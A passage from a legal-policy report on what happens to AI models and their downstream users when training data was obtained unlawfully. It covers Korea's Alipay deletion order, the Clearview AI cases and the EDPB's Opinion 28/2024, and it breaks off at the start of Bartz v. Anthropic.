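Proportionality was much less of a problem for Alipay's model than it would be for Firm A's, where unlawful diaries were 2 percent of the training text. In the commission's account, Alipay built its model for one purpose from Kakao Pay's data, and Kakao Pay had no valid consent for any of it. Kakao Pay was also the only Korean payment method linked to Apple accounts that used Alipay's scoring system. Destroying the model would therefore sacrifice little lawful work and affect few other customers.

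The order may have had little practical effect, however. Kakao Pay had stopped sending data eight months earlier, and Alipay could hardly have scored these customers without daily data on their current balances and the past week's activity. The order does prevent Alipay from restarting the service with the old model or adapting that model for a payment app in another country.

It is not publicly clear whether Alipay destroyed the model. In its announcement, the commission gave no deadline and did not explain how Alipay would have to prove compliance. Press reports on the litigation in 2026 concern a lawsuit by Kakao Pay and mention no challenge by Alipay.

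It is also unclear what happened to the scores Apple had already fetched. The commission's order to Apple concerned what the company tells users in its privacy policy, and the announcement does not mention deleting scores or reviewing payment decisions based on them. Destroying Alipay's model would not erase scores stored on Apple's systems. Old scores quickly lose their predictive value, but they would still show which customers had been short of money.

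Kyoungsic Min, a Korean lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, regards the decision as a precedent. Min argues that model deletion takes away the asset a developer hopes to make money from, and contrasts this with Europe, where regulators had so far concentrated on the data. In a 2021 case against the chatbot maker Scatter Lab, the commission had established that Korea's privacy law applies to AI training data. In *South Korea redefines privacy accountability with Alipay as test case*, the reporters Lee and Swift (2025) likewise see a shift towards regulating the products that companies build from misused data.

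The commission's next major AI case gives less support to this view. In April 2025 it ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to stop unlawful transfers and delete the data it had already sent out of Korea. Min's list of measures does not include deleting a model. The Alipay order shows that the commission is willing to order the destruction of a narrow scoring model, but it is harder to say what it would do about a general chatbot with millions of users.

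### Kakao Pay's lawsuit

Kakao Pay challenged the sanctions against it, and on June 11, 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court dismissed all its claims. The central question was whether Kakao Pay had outsourced data processing to Alipay or provided data to it as a third party. A Korean company that outsources data processing abroad has to tell its customers, for example in its privacy policy. If it provides their data to a third party abroad, it needs their separate consent.

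Kakao Pay argued that Alipay was its contractor. The court agreed with the commission that Alipay worked for Apple, and that Kakao Pay had therefore sent the data to a third party, Apple. The Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* reports that the court relied on the fact that Apple used the scores to decide whether to approve a payment and whether to bill purchases singly or in a batch.

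The court also rejected the argument that users had consented. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that the users' consent covered identification, authentication and billing. The judges found that this was not specific consent to the transfer or the scoring, and noted that Kakao Pay had sent Alipay the data of customers who did not use Apple's services.

박 (2026) reports in *카카오페이 판결 후폭풍…금융권 위수탁 관행 흔들린다* that the court treated the 24 types of data and the resulting scores as conceptually separate but in substance the same information. On that reasoning, Apple had received the customers' data even though it saw only the scores. If other courts apply this approach beyond payments, a company could not avoid responsibility by receiving only the results of someone else's processing. But a score describes one identifiable customer, whereas a model's weights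 describe patterns across millions of people, so the ruling does not establish that a model is the same thing as its training data.

Kakao Pay appealed on June 24. It maintains that the data remained its own, that Alipay was only a contractor, and that the transfer was necessary for the service (손, 2026, *카카오페이 "알리페이 제공은 업무 위탁"…과징금 59억 판결에 항소*). The appeal was still pending in July, when Kang reported that the Financial Services Commission had notified Kakao Pay of a further fine of about 13 billion won and that the police were investigating.

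If Kakao Pay wins, the main reason for destroying Alipay's model disappears, because the commission's case against the model depends on the transfer being unlawful. A higher court could cancel Kakao Pay's penalty but could not restore a model that Alipay had destroyed. An order to stop using the model until the litigation ended would have protected customers almost as well, and a court could have lifted it.

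Financial companies worry about the ruling for a different reason. They buy fraud detection and AI models from outside specialists and have usually treated this as outsourcing. Industry sources in The Asia Business Daily's report fear that a supplier running its own algorithm may now count as a third party, and that its clients would then need customers' consent. One executive in the report says companies must make sure at the contract stage that foreign partners cannot use the data to develop their own platforms. If courts rule as the industry fears, more suppliers will have models that contain data they had no right to receive.

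### Why only Korea's order reached the model builder

The most important difference is legal. Korea has a general privacy statute that applies to everyone who handles personal information, according to *中国企业出海韩国第一关* (2026), a guide by the Chinese newspaper 南方都市报 for companies entering the Korean market. Because Alipay handled personal information, the commission had jurisdiction whether or not Alipay had promised the customers anything.

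The FTC, by contrast, relied on Section 5, and the deception in the OkCupid case was that OkCupid broke a promise to its users. Clarifai had made those users no promise, so to charge it, the FTC would probably have had to argue that requesting and using people's photos without checking that they had agreed was unfair. It would also have had to prove that this caused substantial injury. The argument is plausible, given how few questions Clarifai seems to have asked, but a court might not have accepted it.

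The Korean commission also had better timing and evidence than the FTC. Alipay had received data every day for almost five years, and the commission investigated all three companies together within months of the last transfer. The FTC was investigating a single transfer from 2014 that OkCupid had spent years denying.

Still, the FTC could have required OkCupid to send Clarifai a deletion letter like Rite Aid's, which would not have meant accusing Clarifai of anything. OkCupid would have had to write to only one company, and both it and the FTC knew which one. The Commission approved the settlement 2–0 and announced it on the day Commissioner Mark Meador called deletion an extreme measure. This suggests that the lack of a letter requirement reflected the agency's policy as well as the limits of its powers.

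Clarifai says it deleted its models anyway, after press coverage and questions from a member of Congress. A company whose current product depended on the photos would have had much more reason to resist, and the FTC's settlement would not have let the agency force deletion.

The Korean commission does have an order, but it may be hard to enforce because the company it sanctioned, Alipay Singapore E-Commerce, is based abroad, and the commission cannot easily inspect servers outside Korea. Its strongest leverage is probably commercial, because Alipay needs Korean partners such as Kakao Pay, which are within the commission's reach.

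## Police customers of Clearview AI

Apple had commissioned the model that Alipay ran, so its penalty is a poor guide to what an ordinary API customer can expect. The police forces that bought searches from Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company (not Clarifai), are closer to D in the invented supply chain. They used a finished product on another company's servers and had no part in building it.

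### How the searches work

Clearview's software scans public websites, including social media, and copies every photo in which it finds a face, along with the page's address. As Justice Iyer (2026) describes in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, it then turns each face into a vector, a string of numbers like Everalbum's face embeddings. When a police officer uploads a photo, Clearview returns the stored photos with matching vectors and links to the pages they came from. Because the people in the photos never consented, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial commissioners found in February 2021 that Clearview had broken their laws. The ICO, the British data regulator, reports in *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) that it fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022. Euronews (2024) reports a French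 fine of €20 million that October, and the Dutch regulator added one of €30.5 million in May 2024. Clearview kept collecting images throughout, from about 3 billion when the Canadians investigated to more than 60 billion in 2025, the latter figure coming from the National Law Review.

The police differ from D in that they receive some of the scraped photos, whereas D receives model-generated answers. Each search therefore gives the police a small part of the unlawful dataset, which places them somewhere between D and B, the dataset recipient.

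A police customer of Clearview AI can break the law in two ways. It may handle personal data unlawfully itself, for instance by running facial searches that its own rules do not allow, however Clearview got the photos. Or its searches may be unlawful only because Clearview collected the photos unlawfully. The supplier's violation passes down the supply chain only in the second case.

### Canada's finding against the RCMP

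The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, bought two Clearview licences in October 2019 for its child exploitation centre. Officers elsewhere in the force opened 17 free trial accounts. In January 2020 the RCMP told the privacy commissioner that it did not use Clearview. It corrected this only after news broke the next month that someone had stolen Clearview's client list.

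The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021) found that the RCMP reported 78 uses of Clearview AI, while Clearview's records showed 521 searches. About 6 percent of those searches seemed to be attempts to identify child victims, and the RCMP could not account for about 85 percent.

The commissioner's legal finding did not depend on what the officers had been searching for. Section 4 of the Privacy Act, which governs federal bodies, lets them collect personal information only if it relates directly to one of their programmes or activities. The argument against the RCMP had three steps:

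1. A programme or activity, for the purposes of section 4, includes only what the institution may lawfully do.
2. Clearview had collected the photos in breach of the privacy laws that applied to it.
3. Collecting them from Clearview was therefore outside any legitimate RCMP activity, even though investigating crime is obviously police work.

The argument depends most on its third step, because section 4 does not mention suppliers. The office defended that step by saying that any other reading would let government bodies do their work while rewarding companies that break privacy law. This resembles the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong, except that here the customer has to stop buying to keep the supplier from profiting.

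The RCMP rejected the finding. It argued that section 4 does not expressly require it to confirm that a private supplier collected its data lawfully, and that such a duty would be unreasonable because the force has no expertise in the law governing private companies. It had relied on Clearview's assurance that all the images were publicly available. It accepted that "apparent unlawfulness" by a supplier might matter, but saw none in this case.

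The RCMP had a point about timing. No Canadian regulator had ruled on Clearview by October 2019, and the ruling came seven months after the company left the Canadian market in July 2020. But the force did nothing to check the assurance, and a company is not necessarily allowed to copy a photo into a face database because anyone can see it on a website. A customer that had asked for legal advice and been given the wrong answer would have a better excuse. The commissioner seems to have recognised that the statute was not explicit, since the office urged Parliament to amend it to make clear the RCMP's duty to check its suppliers.

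The RCMP disputed the finding but agreed to follow the recommendations. Within 12 months it would train its decision-makers, keep track of new ways of collecting personal information, assess them before use and set rules on who could approve them. It also agreed to assess whether outside suppliers comply with Canadian privacy law, a duty it had said it did not have. These measures all concern future collection, and the recommendations did not require the RCMP to delete the photos it had already received.

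The commissioner's finding against the RCMP rests on Clearview's wrongdoing, although the commissioner could have looked for separate wrongdoing by the force. The office said the RCMP should have assessed its searches of a privately compiled database of billions of faces under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and the common law limits on police powers, but it did not decide whether the force had breached the Charter. The reasoning in *Burdeau v. McDowell*, the American case about stolen papers, would have favoured the RCMP, since no officer had helped Clearview collect the photos. But the two decisions are compatible, because *Burdeau* concerned a constitutional protection against searches and the RCMP finding concerned a statutory power to collect information.

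### Sweden's fine and the Dutch warning

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, also acted against the police in 2021, but over the police's own use of Clearview. A few employees had used it without authorisation, according to Moldova's National Center for Personal Data Protection. According to *Swedish DPA*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, the police had processed biometric data unlawfully and had not done the required impact assessment. These complaints would have applied even if Clearview had obtained consent for every photo in its database.

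The fine was 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, under the Criminal Data Act. IMY's *Police unlawfully used facial recognition app* lists three further orders. The police had to train their staff and, where confidentiality rules allowed, inform the people whose data they had disclosed to Clearview. They also had to ensure, as far as possible, that Clearview erased this data. The deletion request goes up the supply chain, from customer to supplier, whereas Rite Aid had to write to the recipients of its images. This order has the same weakness, because Clearview was not a party to the Swedish case and was not bound by it. It also covers only the data the police had sent to Clearview, not the photos Clearview had scraped.

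A regulator has good reason to prefer the Swedish ground. It can examine a police force in its own country without first deciding whether an American company broke the law, and its decision still stands if a court later clears the company.

The Dutch regulator nevertheless cited Clearview's own lawbreaking when it announced its fine against the company in September 2024. The regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said that Clearview breaks the law and that "this makes using the services of Clearview illegal". He warned that Dutch organisations using it could expect "hefty fines". The regulator did not accuse any particular Dutch user or explain its legal reasoning. A Dutch company that searched for a face would be processing biometric data itself, so the regulator could probably fine it on the Swedish ground without relying on Clearview's violation. Later that year, the European Data Protection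 Board considered the wider question of whether a company must check an AI model's origin before deploying it.

The warning makes sense as a matter of enforcement, because a regulator that cannot easily collect money from a foreign supplier can still deter the supplier's local customers. The Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) describes four enforcement orders that effectively required Clearview to end its current operations in the EU. But Clearview has no European office, and it had continued those operations after the Dutch investigation. It did not object to the fine and so lost the right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

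### Court rulings on Clearview, 2025 and 2026

A police force can also lose access to Clearview through an order against the company, even if no one has found that the force did anything wrong. In December 2021 British Columbia's privacy commissioner barred Clearview from offering its service to clients in the province. The commissioner also ordered it to make "best efforts" to stop collecting British Columbians' faces without consent and to delete those it already had. The ban affects police forces in the province the way a deletion order against A affects D. The deletion requirement affects Clearview's customers everywhere, because they all search the same database.

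Clearview challenged the order up to British Columbia's Court of Appeal and lost in February 2026. It argued that the order was pointless because it had left Canada, and too vague to enforce. The court held that a company cannot escape a regulator by leaving, and it upheld the "best efforts" wording. According to Osler, a Canadian law firm, the court considered such wording common in privacy orders and said it gives regulators flexibility. Clearview had already told the commissioner, without explaining why, that it could not take steps like those it had agreed to for Illinois residents, which were to stop gathering faces and to block searches. In April 2026 it asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal, according to the court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026).

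A court in Alberta was more sympathetic to Clearview. The province's commissioner had issued a similar order, described in Torys' *L'affaire Clearview en Alberta* (2025). According to the law firm Torkin Manes, the court agreed in May 2025 that Alberta's privacy law applied to Clearview, but found that the parts restricting the use of information people have made public infringed freedom of expression. The law firm Dentons notes that a company scraping photos must still have a reasonable purpose, and that the ruling has implications for similar provisions in federal law.

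The Alberta ruling shows a drawback of holding customers responsible for their supplier's collection. Whether a police force broke the law in 2019 could depend on a constitutional argument that the supplier wins or loses years later, in a case to which the force is not a party. The finding against the RCMP is fairly safe from this ruling, because the commissioner also relied on federal law and on the laws of Quebec and British Columbia. But a successful appeal to the Supreme Court of Canada could weaken the finding. Clearview's challenge in Quebec had not yet reached a decision on the merits when the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface* reviewed the cases.

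In October 2023 a British tribunal set aside the ICO's fine against Clearview because the company's clients were foreign bodies working on national security and law enforcement. It held that this put Clearview's processing outside the scope of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which Britain kept in its own version after Brexit. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025 in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025). It held that the regulation covers a company whose processing is "related to" the monitoring of people's behaviour by someone else, such as a client. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal, which still has to decide whether the fine and the enforcement notice were justified. Because the judges interpreted the EU regulation as well as the British one, their reasoning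 may interest regulators elsewhere in Europe, though EU courts need not follow it.

Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from October 19 to 21, 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the argument of Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO, that a private company cannot claim the immunity of the governments it serves. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's argument that a data deletion order could end its business. This claim serves Clearview's interests, but it is not absurd. Clearview's software takes no account of where the people in its photos live, so the company may find it hard to delete photos of one country's residents without deleting many others. If Clearview closed, police forces in countries where nobody has ruled against the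 service would lose it too.

### A stake in the company

In the United States, people whose faces were in the database sued Clearview and some of its associates soon after the New York Times wrote about the company in January 2020. They also sued the department store Macy's, a Clearview customer. Their strongest claims were under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which sets damages at $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. With so many people in the database, damages at those rates would have been far more than Clearview could pay. The mediator, a retired judge, concluded that it could not afford a judgment even in the tens of millions.

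The two sides settled on equity instead, on terms that Judge Hamilton (2026) explains in *In re Clearview AI*. The claimants would receive the value of a 23 percent stake if Clearview went public, merged or was sold. Otherwise, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the stake or, until September 30, 2027, demand 17 percent of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval. The stake was worth about $51.75 million at Clearview's January 2024 valuation of $225 million. Clearview would not have to delete anything or change how it operates.

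A federal judge in Illinois approved the settlement in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeal court, vacated the approval on July 13, 2026, because of how the claimants would share the money. Illinois residents would get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one, and nobody had represented this last group separately in the negotiations. The appeal court found nothing inherently wrong with paying people in equity or leaving out an injunction. The case went back to the lower court, where the parties may agree on a similar settlement.

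Equity has some appeal as a remedy because it gives claimants part of whatever the company gained from their data without requiring a court to destroy anything. It resembles the proportional share of the property that an embezzler's employer might receive. But no one traced the 23 percent to the claimants' photos. The parties bargained for a stake large enough to be worth something to the claimants but small enough not to deter the new investors Clearview needed.

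The objectors' main complaint was that the settlement would turn the victims into shareholders, whose payment depends on the success of the practice they sued over. Public Citizen, the advocacy group whose lawyers represented the objectors, argued that the settlement required class members to endorse that practice. A coalition of states wanted an injunction, or at least a way for anyone in the country to opt out of the database, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). Hamilton replied that the claims that might have produced an injunction were weak or untested, and that holding out for one would have meant a trial that could have used up Clearview's money. That is a fair defence of the settlement for these claimants, but the objection to equity as a general substitute for deletion still stands, because each new police contract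 would make the claimants' stake more valuable.

The settlement would have changed very little for police customers. They would have kept the service, and no court would have ruled on whether Clearview's collection was lawful, so their own legal position would have been no clearer. All eight original class representatives refused the settlement, and the lawyers who negotiated it said that some of the representatives' attorneys wanted to sue Clearview's customers as a group. The lead lawyers replaced the eight with four people who agreed to the terms.

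An earlier settlement, which the American Civil Liberties Union reached with Clearview in an Illinois court in 2022, had a much larger effect on who can buy searches. It permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to the database unless it complies with the Illinois law. Retailers like Macy's have lost access, and since the settlement, if not before, Clearview's customers have all been government agencies, including police forces, and their contractors.

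## The European data protection board's opinion on models trained unlawfully

When the Dutch regulator warned Clearview's customers in September 2024, it did not explain why a supplier's lawbreaking should make a customer's use illegal. On December 17, 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data regulators, answered a broader version of that question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The opinion considers whether a developer that unlawfully trained a model on personal data, or another firm, can lawfully go on using the model. Ireland's regulator had asked for an answer because the national regulators had no common position.

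The opinion does not decide individual cases, but regulators should take "utmost account" of it in their investigations. Under the GDPR, processing covers almost anything an organisation does with personal data, including storing it, and the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A controller needs a legal basis for processing. AI developers often rely on legitimate interest, which allows processing that is necessary for a lawful purpose unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh that purpose.

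The EDPB considered only training that lacked a legal basis. It set aside other breaches, such as failing to inform people, and did not analyse the stricter rules on sensitive data such as health records. It noted a Court of Justice ruling that one sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under those rules if the collector could not separate the items when gathering them. Firm A in the invented supply chain trained its model on medical diaries, so it would have to satisfy those rules as well.

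### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a regulator first has to establish whether the model still holds personal data. In the EDPB's view, training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reproduce it. A model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person whose data went into it:

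1. that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model
2. that someone could obtain it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident

The regulator has to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given its cost, the time it takes and the available technology. Weights that pass the test while a company keeps them internal might therefore fail it once the company publishes them, because an unknown number of people could then use unknown methods on them. A filter on the model's answers makes the second kind of leak less likely, but it doesn't protect against someone who has the weights.

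The developer has to supply the evidence. Regulators should look at how it chose its sources, whether it filtered out personal data, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the weights. They should also look at its tests, although passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks that the test covered. If the documents do not convince a regulator, the regulator can conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

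A's model would fail if even one diary could be extracted from it. In a webinar presentation the following April, the secretariat of the EDPB (2025) conceded that "the bar is high".

### When the same firm trains and deploys the model

Suppose A runs its own model and some of the diaries can still be extracted from it. A regulator can stop A in two ways. One is to correct the original breach by ordering A to erase the data it processed unlawfully. A can then no longer process that data in any later activity, including running the model.

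A regulator can also find that the deployment is itself unlawful, but the EDPB does not treat this as automatic. Regulators have to decide whether training and deployment serve separate purposes, and how far the missing legal basis for the training affects what came after it. If A relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the unlawful training counts against A when the regulator weighs its interest against the diary-keepers'. The EDPB mentions people's expectations as one factor, and A would do badly there because it had promised to keep the diaries private.

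### When another firm deploys it

The EDPB keeps the two firms' responsibilities separate. Each controller has to make sure that its own processing is lawful, and the regulator should examine both. The deploying firm does not inherit the developer's breach, but it should have made "an appropriate assessment" of whether the developer trained the model unlawfully. The opinion gives an open-ended set of things to check:

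- **The source of the data**, for example whether it came from a data breach.
- **Earlier findings**, meaning whether a regulator or court has found that the training infringed the GDPR.
- **The risk to people in the training data**, if the firm relies on legitimate interest. A serious breach by the developer counts against the firm. Filters or access limits count in its favour if it cannot get around them.

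The higher the risk to those people, the more thorough the assessment should be. The EU's AI Act also requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to declare that their systems comply with data protection law. A regulator may take that declaration into account, but it does not prove that the system complies.

An earlier finding of unlawful processing makes it much harder for the deploying firm to claim ignorance. The EDPB tells regulators to consider whether a ruling meant that the firm "could not ignore that the initial processing was unlawful". A ruling therefore works much like notice under the American Restatement, except that nobody has to send a letter. Before a ruling, a firm that asked sensible questions and got plausible answers has probably done enough. After one, it would have to explain why its own use is lawful despite the breach, and the EDPB leaves open the possibility that it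 could.

The opinion does not address a ruling made after the firm has deployed the model. But a controller's duty lasts as long as its processing, so a firm that learns of such a ruling should probably repeat the assessment.

*Do LLMs actually store data?*, by lawyers at Simmons & Simmons, argues that checking a language model's training would take considerable effort. The Canadian police made a similar objection when their regulator expected them to check Clearview. A small firm can search for rulings and ask its supplier for documents, but it cannot audit trillions of words it has never seen. The EDPB's sliding scale is a partial answer to this objection. A bigger weakness is that regulators often act years after the data was collected, so a ruling, the most useful item on the list, may not exist yet when a firm is choosing a model.

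### When the developer first makes the model anonymous

If a firm can show that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the EDPB concludes that the unlawful training should not affect later use, whether by the developer or by someone else. If the firm then processes new personal data, such as its customers' questions, the GDPR applies to that processing, but the unlawful training does not make it unlawful.

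The EDPB's approach could let an unscrupulous developer train on data it had no right to use, remove the traces, and keep a valuable model. The regulator could still fine it for the training, but only a large fine would cancel the gain. Under the FTC's orders, the developer would lose the model even after removing the traces, because those orders depend on how a company obtained the data. Belkadi and Jasserand (2023) had criticised this American approach in *From Algorithmic Destruction to Algorithmic Imprint*, arguing that regulators should find out whether a model contains traces of personal data before requiring the developer to delete or retrain it. The EDPB adopted much the same test for later use of a model.

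The European Data Protection Board's opinion lets regulators take corrective measures against the original training even when the model is anonymous, and its list of those measures includes erasing the model. A regulator would struggle to justify erasure as proportionate if nobody's data remained in the weights.

### The power to order erasure

Regulators can fine a developer, limit its processing for a time, or order it to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If erasing only that part is impossible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order has to be proportionate, and the EDPB names four factors that regulators may weigh:

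- the risks to the people concerned
- the gravity of the breach
- whether the measure is technically and financially feasible
- the volume of personal data involved

They may also consider whether the developer could put things right by other means, such as retraining.

The factors conflict in Firm A's case. The breach was serious and the data intimate, but the diaries were only 2 percent of the text, and A can separate them from the rest. A regulator could reasonably require A to erase the diaries and stop using the model until A has retrained it without them. Wilf-Townsend's proposal for American courts would lead to a similar result.

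National law can be stricter. The EDPB cites an Italian provision that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection rules. The provision resembles the American exclusionary rule, but it applies to data, so its effect on a model would again depend on whether the weights contain such data.

### Passing an erasure down the chain

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased on several grounds, including unlawful processing, and a regulator can order erasure even if nobody has asked for it. Under Article 17(2), a controller that has made the data public must take reasonable steps, given the technology and the cost, to tell other controllers using the data that the person wants links and copies erased. Article 19 requires a controller to report an erasure to every recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate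 effort. If the person asks, the controller must also name the recipients.

Together these provisions resemble Rite Aid's duty to write to the recipients of its images, except that they apply to every controller without a negotiated order. They also have more effect on a recipient covered by the GDPR. If B, which copied A's dataset, receives an Article 19 notice, it has its own duty to erase diaries it has no legal basis for keeping.

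The EDPB thinks that a developer may also have to notify a firm that deploys its model. Such a notice is harder to act on. If A tells B which entries to delete, B can find them in its copy, but C, the fine-tuner, has no entries to delete. To remove one diary from the weights, C would have to retrain the model, for which it lacks the training data, or try machine unlearning. Velli (2024), in an academic summary of the opinion, writes more generally that erasure may be technically complex for AI models.

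A also has a reason not to send the notice. Article 19 covers recipients of personal data, so by notifying C, A would be admitting that its weights contain some. If A maintains that the model is anonymous, it has no duty to notify C. And because A published the weights, it may not know who has them. A warning on the download page might count as a reasonable step under Article 17(2), but a firm that has already downloaded the model has no reason to return to the page.

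### Hamburg's opposite view

Five months before the opinion, Hamburg's data protection commissioner took a simpler position in the discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). The commissioner argued that large language models store no personal data, so a developer's unlawful training cannot make another firm's use of the model unlawful.

These models break text into fragments, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". A model's weights record how likely one fragment is to follow another in a given context. The commissioner cited Court of Justice case law in which information such as an IP address or a vehicle identification number is personal data because it relates to a particular person. In the commissioner's view, a fragment like "ller" does not relate to anyone, and the link between "Mü" and "ller" is a fact about the German language.

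Researchers have made models reproduce training data, but the HmbBfDI doubted that this changes the legal position. A person counts as identifiable only if someone could identify them lawfully and without disproportionate effort. The HmbBfDI thought that extracting the data requires expertise, as well as access to the training data to confirm the results, and may be illegal in Germany. The Danish regulator had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report.

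A text file can contain Mia Müller's name even though it stores the name as a series of codes for letters, none of which relates to her. The argument about fragments would wrongly imply that it doesn't. The deciding factor is whether someone can get the information back out. The EDPB similarly points out that information can relate to a person even in an encoded form that only a machine can read.

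The argument about effort is better, but it depends on how hard the attacks are, which varies between models and over time. It also overlooks easy cases. VISCHER (2024), a Swiss law firm, gives the example of asking a chatbot who heads the Swiss data protection authority, which requires no attack. VISCHER considers the prompt the means of identification, so whether anyone is likely to use it has to be decided for each application. Germany's federal regulator, BfDI (2025), also departed from Hamburg's view when it opened a consultation on AI models with the statement that they "can reproduce personal information verbatim".

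Hamburg's data protection authority and the EDPB agree that unlawful training does not affect the use of a model that holds no personal data, but they disagree about which models qualify. Hamburg's view would cover every language model, while the EDPB requires proof for each one. Hamburg published its paper to stimulate debate, and the EDPB's later opinion leaves regulators little room for a blanket exemption. Even under Hamburg's view, a firm that deploys a model remains responsible for personal data in its prompts and answers, and needs a legal basis for any personal data it uses in fine-tuning.

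### What has changed since the opinion

The EDPB adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) in July 2026, and the consultation closed on October 30, according to Rijo (2026) in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*. The draft covers a firm that trains on a dataset scraped by someone else, but not a broker that only holds datasets for others. Regulators would have to decide case by case which of the firms involved is a controller.

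Courts have so far ruled on related questions. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, so it did not have to decide what follows from unlawful training. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. A firm like C might try to extend that reasoning to model weights. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models stored song lyrics, but the case concerned copyright.

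No European regulator is publicly known to have used the opinion to have a large model erased. The Irish regulator, which asked for the opinion, prefers to step in earlier. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how companies voluntarily bring AI products to it before launch. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on December 4, 2026, announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on users' private messages. Early intervention avoids the problem of downstream copies, but it works only if the developer discloses its plans.

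The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments that includes a new GDPR article on legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI. Member states opposed that article in April 2026, as reported in Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but accepted a version of it on October 21. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to build and run AI, while keeping the weighing of interests and the right to object. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would instead make processing for AI automatically lawful and that the safeguards merely repeat existing duties.

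On either reading, fewer developers would train without a legal basis, so the EDPB's questions about later use would arise less often. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states would keep the current definition of personal data, so the test for an anonymous model would probably remain.

The member states' text is stricter about sensitive data, which it would allow in a training set only if its presence was incidental. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. A May 2026 draft, described in Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, gave re-engineering a model as an example of disproportionate effort. Containment would then be the fallback when erasure is too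 hard. Containment can work for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot keep the data in them away from third parties. Nor would the fallback help A, which gathered its diaries on purpose. None of this is law yet, and KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027.

### How the scenarios apply to C, D and E

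An erasure order against A would not bind C, the fine-tuner, but C has its own duties as a controller under European law. If diaries can still be extracted from C's version, C processes them whenever it stores or runs the weights, and a regulator can act against it directly. A's filters would not help, because C holds the weights and could remove the filters. C should have asked A where the training text came from. Once a regulator or court has ruled against A, C would have to show either that its version is anonymous or that its interest in using the model outweighs the diary-keepers' interests. C could try to prove anonymity by testing its own weights, but it does not know which diaries to look for.

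D, the API customer, fits the EDPB's scenarios less well. The opinion describes a second controller that has acquired the model and processes the personal data itself, whereas D only sends requests to A's servers. The first step would be to establish whether D and A are separate or joint controllers, or whether A processes data on D's behalf. If D is a controller for what the model does with the diaries, it should make the same enquiries as C, but it can argue more strongly than C can that the risk is low, because it cannot bypass A's filters. The EDPB's duties would probably affect D less than an order against A would.

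The opinion does not discuss distillation, so E's position must be inferred from its general rules. E trained a new model on the answers of A's model. If those answers included passages from the diaries, E collected and trained on personal data and needs its own legal basis. Otherwise, E never processed the diaries, and the GDPR gives a regulator no grounds to act against E's model over them, however much E gained from A's breach.

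## Pirated books: Bartz v. Anthropic and the companies that trained on copied datasets

Copyright liability depends on who made a copy and whether the law excuses it. A company may therefore not be liable for training a model but still owe a large sum for the files it trained on. This is roughly what happened to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

### Judge Alsup's ruling

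The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. The evidence showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, starting with Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that an independent developer had posted online. Two larger batches came from the pirate libraries Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

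In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled on whether this was fair use, the American doctrine that excuses some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Alsup divided Anthropic's copying into three parts:

- **Training.** Copying books to train language models was fair use. Alsup considered the purpose very different from that of the books themselves, and compared it to a person reading widely in order to learn to write. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users copies of their books.
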